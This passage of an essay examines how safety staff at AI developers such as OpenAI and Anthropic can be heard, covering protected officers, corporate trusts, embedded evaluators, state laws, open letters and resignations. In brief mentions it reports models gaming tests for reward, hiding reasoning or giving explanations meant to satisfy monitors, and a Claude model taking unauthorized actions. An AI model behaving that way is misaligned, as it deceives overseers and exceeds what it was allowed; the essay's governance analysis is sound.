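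Having to answer to outsiders can make staff more powerful. A permanent secretary who tells the minister "I would have to defend this to the committee" has an argument that does not depend on the minister's goodwill or on winning the technical debate. A head of safety who expected to explain each launch to a public body could say the same to a chief executive.

### How much better the government does

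Civil servants also escape much scrutiny. One reason is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many committees and offices handle a policy that outsiders can't tell who contributed what, and the people who made the rules have often left before anyone finds out that the rules don't work. The usual solution is for the minister to answer for everyone, so ordinary officials seldom face an outside forum. The British Treasury officials Peter Hall studied kept their economic model secret until members of Parliament forced them to release it.

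Some public bodies also have a weak mandate. Congress never authorised or funded the US AI Safety Institute, according to Reich, and the Commerce Department set it up with money left over in its budget. Stanford paid Reich's salary while he worked there. The institute could test new models before release because the companies had agreed to the testing.

These are good reasons not to treat every official as speaking for the public. But Congress could have abolished the institute or given it legal powers, and voters could replace the politicians who oversaw it. That possibility distinguishes the institute from a private team. Bovens' definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and usually nobody imposes any.

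Private staff also see models earlier and can act faster. They can look at a model during training and ask a colleague to stop a run the same evening, while an official may have to wait until the company is ready to share a version. Reich even thinks it is good for democracies to lag behind new technology, since a government that regulates too early has to guess how people will use it. But the lag is much less reassuring if the dangerous period is the few weeks before anyone outside the company knows that a model exists.

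Accountability in Bovens' sense mostly comes after the event, so it allows quick decisions. A researcher could stop a run at night and explain why to an outside body a month later. Knowing they will have to explain themselves may also make people more careful beforehand. Explaining a decision afterwards works well for mistaken delays, which a company can undo, but badly for approvals that lead to irreversible harm, where the case for an outside check in advance is stronger.

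A profession could offer a quicker forum than a parliament. Doctors answer to disciplinary tribunals of their peers, which avoid the problem of many hands by judging each person's own contribution. Reich considers AI research immature by comparison. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos, other researchers excluded him from their conferences and journals. Reich says he is still waiting for someone to name an individual AI developer whose reputation suffered for breaking a professional norm without breaking the law. Professional standards would give safety staff something besides company policy to cite, although the profession would still choose those standards for everybody else.

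### Officers whom the law protects

Legislators have sometimes protected people who do a particular job from interference by the organisation that pays them. Many organisations that handle personal data in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and monitors whether they obey it. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer early in data protection issues and provide the resources and access the job requires. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer also deals with the regulator, and people whose data the organisation holds can contact the officer, which gives the role a link to the public that a head of safety lacks.

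The officer can't block a project. Management decides whether to proceed and remains responsible for obeying the law. The officer's protection ensures a hearing on whether the organisation is using data lawfully, a question legislators have already framed. An officer who thought a lawful business should not exist would have no special authority to say so.

Evidence on whether the protection works is mixed. In 2023, data protection authorities from 25 European countries and bodies questioned organisations and their officers, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, reported in 2024 that most officers said they got no instructions on how to do their work. But it also found that some officers had too few resources, some had conflicting duties and some did not report to top management. These findings rest mainly on the respondents'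 own accounts, and a frightened officer might not admit to taking orders.

The GDPR forbids dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but an employer can give another reason, which the officer then has to show is a pretext. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, saying it had reorganised and outsourced the work. German law went further than the GDPR and allowed such an officer to be dismissed only for a serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may add such protection. An officer's job security therefore depends partly on national employment law.

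The rules on conflicts of interest would be awkward for AI developers. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may not also hold a role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes data. A similar rule for AI would stop an executive who runs research from also being the protected safety officer. OpenAI's head of safety could still qualify, but would have to report to the top of the company instead of to a vice-president of research and safety.

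American inspectors general have stronger powers. Under a 1978 law, they investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. They can demand documents, and in most agencies the head can't stop an investigation. They report to both Congress and the agency head, who may add comments to their regular reports but may not change them. This addresses uncertainty absorption, because Congress gets the inspector's own words.

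Inspectors general identify billions of dollars in possible savings each year, though the savings depend on agencies acting on the recommendations. Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that inspectors had focused more on whether people followed rules than on whether programmes were well designed. Independence evidently lets inspectors give unwelcome answers, but it doesn't necessarily encourage them to ask different questions.

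The protection also failed when a president ignored it. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before dismissing an inspector general, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, noting that the president could give notice and dismiss them again. A safety officer with a legal right to notice might be similarly exposed if the chief executive only had to wait a month before dismissing them.

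### Boards and trusts that companies designed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up their own forums that were supposed to make the company answer to more than its investors. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. On paper this was complete accountability, since a forum judged an actor and imposed the most serious consequence it could.

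Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. Ilya Sutskever, who was one of those directors and also a leader of the company's Superalignment team, had signed the letter too. A forum needs more than the legal right to remove someone if the staff and investors can leave and take most of what makes the company valuable. The episode is weaker evidence about safety itself, because a law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products.

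OpenAI then created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first a member, but in September 2024 the company made it a board committee without him, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it the power to delay a launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee, which can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its members can therefore question the criteria as well as the results. The two attorneys general are elected, which gives the arrangement an indirect public mandate.

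That authority belongs to directors, not to the safety team. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations, so the directors could still receive the testers' findings only as an executive's summary. The committee would be more useful to staff if they could send it their own reports without asking permission.

Anthropic chose a different design. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public mission and the interests of the people the company affects alongside profit. Anthropic added a trust that holds a special class of shares, which lets the trustees elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who have no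 financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

The October 2026 prospectus for Anthropic's share sale gives the trust a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors divide the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. The founders' share lapses only after the number of founders in the arrangement has stayed below three for 90 days.

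The trust can impose a serious consequence, but indirectly. It can elect and remove directors but can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Its influence also depends on keeping its seats filled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) recorded in early October that the trust could choose four of seven directors but that one of those four seats was empty. Its appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

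The trustees have no obvious body to answer to. They elect their successors, and nobody elected by the public chooses or removes them. The trust agreement is not public, loops notes, so outsiders can't check what information the trustees can demand or how someone might dissolve the trust. The trust makes Anthropic less dependent on investors, who have narrow interests but real power to hold it to account, and makes it answer instead to a small group that chooses its own members.

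The trust's expertise is also broader than its purpose might suggest. In October the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. Such a mixed group may be suited to deciding which risks are acceptable, but it would depend on safety staff to explain them.

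Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both men to the board, so the committee doesn't depend on the founders' votes. The committee could give safety staff a sympathetic audience, but the trust's power to choose directors gives no authority to the people who test the models.

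### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

In the autumn of 2026 the companies began to let outsiders work inside them as "embedded evaluators". Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would bring them in with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Apollo Research, which tests models itself, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It adds that a model may already be dangerous while the company uses it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

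Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

METR, the nonprofit that helped invent responsible scaling policies, has the fullest access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

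Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio started in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish, subject to redactions they may dispute.

METR's arrangement covers explanation, questions and judgement on Bovens' scale. Bovens accepts that an actor can voluntarily take on the duty to explain. The arrangement is weaker on consequences, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a launch. Like an ombudsman, METR needs somebody more powerful to read its report, which at present could be the trust, a regulator or worried customers.

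The company also chooses its outside evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Nonprofits such as METR avoid that conflict but have to find money elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in Formosa Deportiva, asks who will pay for all this and says evaluators need a viable business model.

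OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to hire them voluntarily. But he says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors don't get employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker promise than Altman's. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the assessors can hold OpenAI to account only as far as its latest promise allows.

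Embedded evaluators give a safety team no formal authority, but they may be its most useful ally. A researcher whose warning is ignored usually can't publish it, but an evaluator who reaches the same conclusion might be able to. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, since people speak less freely when a manager is listening. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals matters here whatever its outcome, because staff who think that talking to evaluators could get them fired will say as little as possible.

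Outside evaluators might replace the internal team's voice instead of strengthening it. An executive who dislikes a warning could answer that the outside experts found nothing wrong, even if they had only a few weeks to study a system the staff had worked on for a year.

### Duties that bind the company

Public law is starting to add consequences that a company can't waive. Most of this law follows what Bovens calls the corporate strategy, in which the forum holds the whole organisation responsible without sorting out which employee did what. This avoids the problem of many hands, but it means the company, rather than its safety team, usually has the legal duties and rights.

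| Measure | What it asks of the company | What the safety team gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter (2025) | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Clear responsibilities, adequate resources and some independence |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents to the state | Protection for staff who report certain dangers |
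| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours | No power over decisions |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | No direct authority |

The EU code comes closest to giving the team a position of its own. A company that signs has to decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them and who checks that work. It must give those people enough staff, information and computing power, and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. It must often also bring in qualified outside evaluators. Companies don't have to sign, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and following the code is one way to show compliance. A team that keeps losing its computing time to product launches could therefore point to a commitment the company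 has made to a regulator, although the code doesn't let the team overrule anyone.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The sum is modest, but the law could still help staff. Ahlawat and colleagues found that a legal requirement was the argument executives in product teams were least able to resist, and SB 53 gives the framework some of that force. Staff can now ask the company's lawyers whether a shortcut would violate the framework. But the same lawyers have a reason to keep the next version vague, and California lets the company decide most of the content.

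The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers. This gives the public a specialised forum, and safety staff will probably write much of the material it receives. Depending on how the office works, it could ask those staff to explain their findings or hear only from the company's lawyers. If it speaks to the staff, their own assessment is more likely to get through management intact.

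The accord has the least force. There is no penalty for breaking it, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "self-policing", Formosa Deportiva reports. It has had some effect, since OpenAI was fulfilling a public promise made under the accord when it hired its assessors.

Developers also help to write the laws that govern them. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for a draft federal bill that it shared with Congress. By his account, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block an AI system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but said it had also played a key part in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Legislators need the technical knowledge of safety and policy staff, but staff who help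 draft a bill do so as employees of a company it would regulate.

A legislature could give safety staff independent authority by borrowing from the rules on data protection officers, which bar employers from instructing them on how to do their job, protect them from dismissal for doing it and let them report directly to the board. Requiring a safety officer to report to a regulator as well, as inspectors general do to Congress, would give someone outside the company the power to hold the officer to account. The hard part would be deciding what the officer should enforce, because data protection officers have the GDPR to apply, while no legislature has yet decided how large a risk of catastrophe an AI developer may take.

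## What can staff do when the company does not take up their question?

Safety staff who fail to interest their managers in a question can keep arguing inside the company, appeal to people outside it, or resign. The classic study of this choice is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. He called leaving an organisation "exit", whether as a customer, a party member or an employee, and any attempt to change it by complaint or protest "voice".

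### Why people who could leave get a hearing

Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient for years even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that competition had taken away the customers who would have complained loudest, and that public funds had made up for the lost revenue. The loss of customers therefore did not force the improvement that economists would normally expect.

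A threat to leave strengthens a complaint because managers stand to lose something by ignoring it, but staff who carry out the threat are no longer there to complain. Suppose three members of a ten-person test team think a launch review addresses the wrong question. While they stay, their manager has to consider how hard they would be to replace. If all three resign, the company faces that difficulty once, and the next review is left to the seven who were content with the question.

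Hirschman argues that loyalty usually makes people put off leaving and try harder to be heard first. It can also make them slower to speak up, because people who sacrificed a lot to join an organisation have a reason not to notice that it is getting worse. But he thought they might protest more fiercely once they noticed.

Staff at a frontier developer have scarce skills, so their threat to leave should carry weight. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which helped to restore Sam Altman as chief executive. A few safety researchers can't make a comparable threat.

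Leaving is expensive for staff because technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments over several years, and someone who resigns gives up those not yet received. A stock market listing gives recent recruits more to lose by leaving, while long-serving staff who can now sell their shares may find it easier to go.

Many safety staff also believe that their presence makes the company safer. Hirschman saw that this belief can keep people from leaving almost indefinitely when an organisation's product affects everyone, because it would still affect them after they left. The worse the organisation gets, the more important it seems to have a careful person inside. He thought this helped explain why so few officials who opposed the Vietnam War resigned from Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections they expected and could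 discount. OpenAI's dissent reports could become just as easy to discount if every training run gets a compulsory objection and a routine reply.

Staff who leave can also start a rival company. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a role. One of them, Dario Amodei, now uses competition for staff to put pressure on other companies. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives managers information that a silent departure would not. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice partly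 to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

### Dissent inside the companies

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported that researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether to keep developing their most advanced models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn reward by gaming tests, and advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

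Some of the insiders thought these problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Mint reported that several doubted how seriously management took safety. So employees at both companies were asking whether to train a model at all. This is not a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because the issue had reached the executives. It is hard to tell how many employees wanted training to stop, since two dozen sources could represent a large faction or a small one.

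Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company agreed to stop training.

Six days after the article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. The company's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned the delay, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so the article can't have caused it and the timing isn't evidence that the leak worked. Arguments inside the company before October might have led to the delay, but no public evidence settles this.

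The leak did reach politicians. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the next year.

### Paying for silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Under the exit documents, anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had never used it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would not cancel their vested equity.

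These terms weakened both of Hirschman's mechanisms, exit and voice. Staff who wanted to leave and remain free to speak had to risk losing a large sum, and those who accepted the terms couldn't tell the public why they had left.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public" (quoted in The Hill). But their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

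The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to promise not to retaliate, and to accept open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public. The New York Post (2024) reported that 11 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

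The signatories wanted a procedure that would let employees safely raise questions about what their company was building. They did not ask any company to change what it was building. California later wrote part of this procedure into law.

### A letter the companies endorsed

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, had much wider support. Its signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that research.

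The open letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google and its DeepMind division. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, had signed anonymously, even though Amodei himself had signed the letter. Some may have feared their employer, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention online.

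The signatories also included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it believed AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

Mowshowitz attributes the broad support partly to the wording. The letter did not call for a slowdown now, and the word "pacing" did not commit signers to a pause, so people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording was too accommodating. He argued that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it, and nobody would begin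 a joint statement by describing how the bridge could improve commutes.

A company could endorse this letter without giving up much immediately, since the request went to the government. Right to Warn, by contrast, asked companies to give up powers over their own staff. It is also hard to treat this letter as evidence that employees persuaded their managers, because many executives signed it, including some of those managers.

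The letter's signatories still changed the question from whether a particular model is too dangerous, which safety frameworks address, to how fast the whole industry should move and how anyone could control its speed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace. An employee who takes this position doesn't need to claim any authority to set the pace.

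### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to be first because no rival would be as careful (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

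According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone to develop technology of this kind, so his disagreement with them was about aims and authority.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

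Coxon and Hubinger agreed about much of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay. Hubinger's reply may have been more informative, because he was responsible for the work he described as incomplete. The exchange shows that senior staff at Anthropic could speak bluntly in public about the size of the risk, but not that a junior employee could safely have disclosed an unwelcome test result.

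Coxon found an outside audience. His posts drew millions of views, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, who had already introduced a bill on advanced AI, urged Congress to act.

Shaya Zarkesh, who had worked on reinforcement learning and led a research infrastructure team, also left Anthropic that summer. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published in November, he describes how a belief in the company's good intentions can postpone doubt. If Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and each compromise that helps it stay ahead becomes easier to justify. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do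 capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to distrust competitors, because its reason for racing them weakens as their intentions look better. He recognised how much this had affected his thinking only after he left. In this he resembles Hirschman's loyal member, who is slow to notice a decline because noticing would be painful. But he formed much of this view after resigning, and people who leave a company also have a motive to believe they were right to go. He gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices.

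Neither man worked on a safety team, so their departures had a different effect from a safety researcher's. A company loses a little of its ability to build models when someone who trains them leaves, but it loses some of its ability to find or reduce their dangers when a safety researcher does. Safety staff therefore have a better reason to stay and keep quiet. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter painfully short of specifics. Outsiders could learn from it that he was worried, but it gave them little to check or act on.

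### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 gives special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or company policy to stop these employees from reporting certain information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so.

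The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A tester's concern could then reach them in the tester's own words, without a manager softening it first.

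Coxon and Zarkesh probably would not have qualified for protection under SB 53, because they built models and research systems rather than assessing risks. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking. But SB 53's list of reporting channels does not include social media posts or conversations with outside evaluators, and the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals is partly about contact with evaluators.

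The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, including former employees and contractors. It would protect reports about violations of federal law, security failures that could let foreign parties obtain AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

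A researcher might report that managers removed a failed biological test from a file before a launch. An investigator can look for the missing test and ask who deleted it. The same researcher might also write that the company should stop building more capable models because nobody has agreed to bear the risk. That message gives an investigator nothing to investigate, and the conduct it describes may be legal.

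A law could ban employers from punishing the second message too, but it would have to distinguish principled dissent from an ordinary refusal to do the job. A company might reasonably move someone off a project she thinks should not exist. Right to Warn's "culture of open criticism" would help her more than most whistleblower laws, but companies adopt such a culture voluntarily and can abandon it.

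### After the endorsement

Neither company treated its endorsement of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" as a promise to slow down, and the letter did not require them to make one. Both slowed some work anyway, but by their own accounts the summer's pauses were due more to incidents and test results than to the letter. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a temporary pause of its own about two weeks later.

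Less than a week after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first reason he gave was how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. His sequel of 30 November describes in more detail what Anthropic did. Besides delaying pretraining, it moved more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment and related problems (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

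Amodei presents all this as a voluntary sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks that pausing or halting progress altogether is "infeasible and undesirable".

The blog Tech Trenches is unconvinced, because outsiders never saw the original November date and can't verify when pretraining starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The company also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading. The blog still accepts that there was probably some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

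There is less doubt that investors tolerated the delay. Heath (2026) had suggested that the market would react strongly if a listed company copied OpenAI's August slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day its delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

When assessing OpenAI, Zarkesh gives most weight to its decision to publish its models' perplexity figures, which laboratories normally keep secret. He calls this a real act of good faith towards the shared pacing the letter's signatories wanted. He adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to favour it.

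### Whether new goals need an outside public

If Hall's account of third-order change applies here, staff can't change a company's main goal until failures discredit it and outsiders take up an alternative. By the end of 2026 there had been several public failures, and people in Congress were listening to dissenting employees, but both companies still intended to build more capable models. These cases are consistent with the prediction but don't test it hard. A harder test would be a company that gave up its goal at the urging of its own staff while the public took no interest.

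The routes reached different audiences. Internal dissenters raised the question of whether to train at all with the executives, who did not stop training. The July letter, with the executives' help, made the industry's pace a matter for government. Coxon and the people who spoke to Axios got politicians to propose limits that neither company had accepted, including the ban Sanders promised.

Amodei's position is harder to interpret. He runs Anthropic and says AI is advancing too fast. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but his own company waits 14 days. He argues that one company acting alone would only lose its place to a less careful rival. If he is right, even a chief executive needs outside help to change the goal, and a researcher several levels below him needs it more. Coxon would answer that executives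 who believe this can still stop, and that each cites the others as the reason not to.
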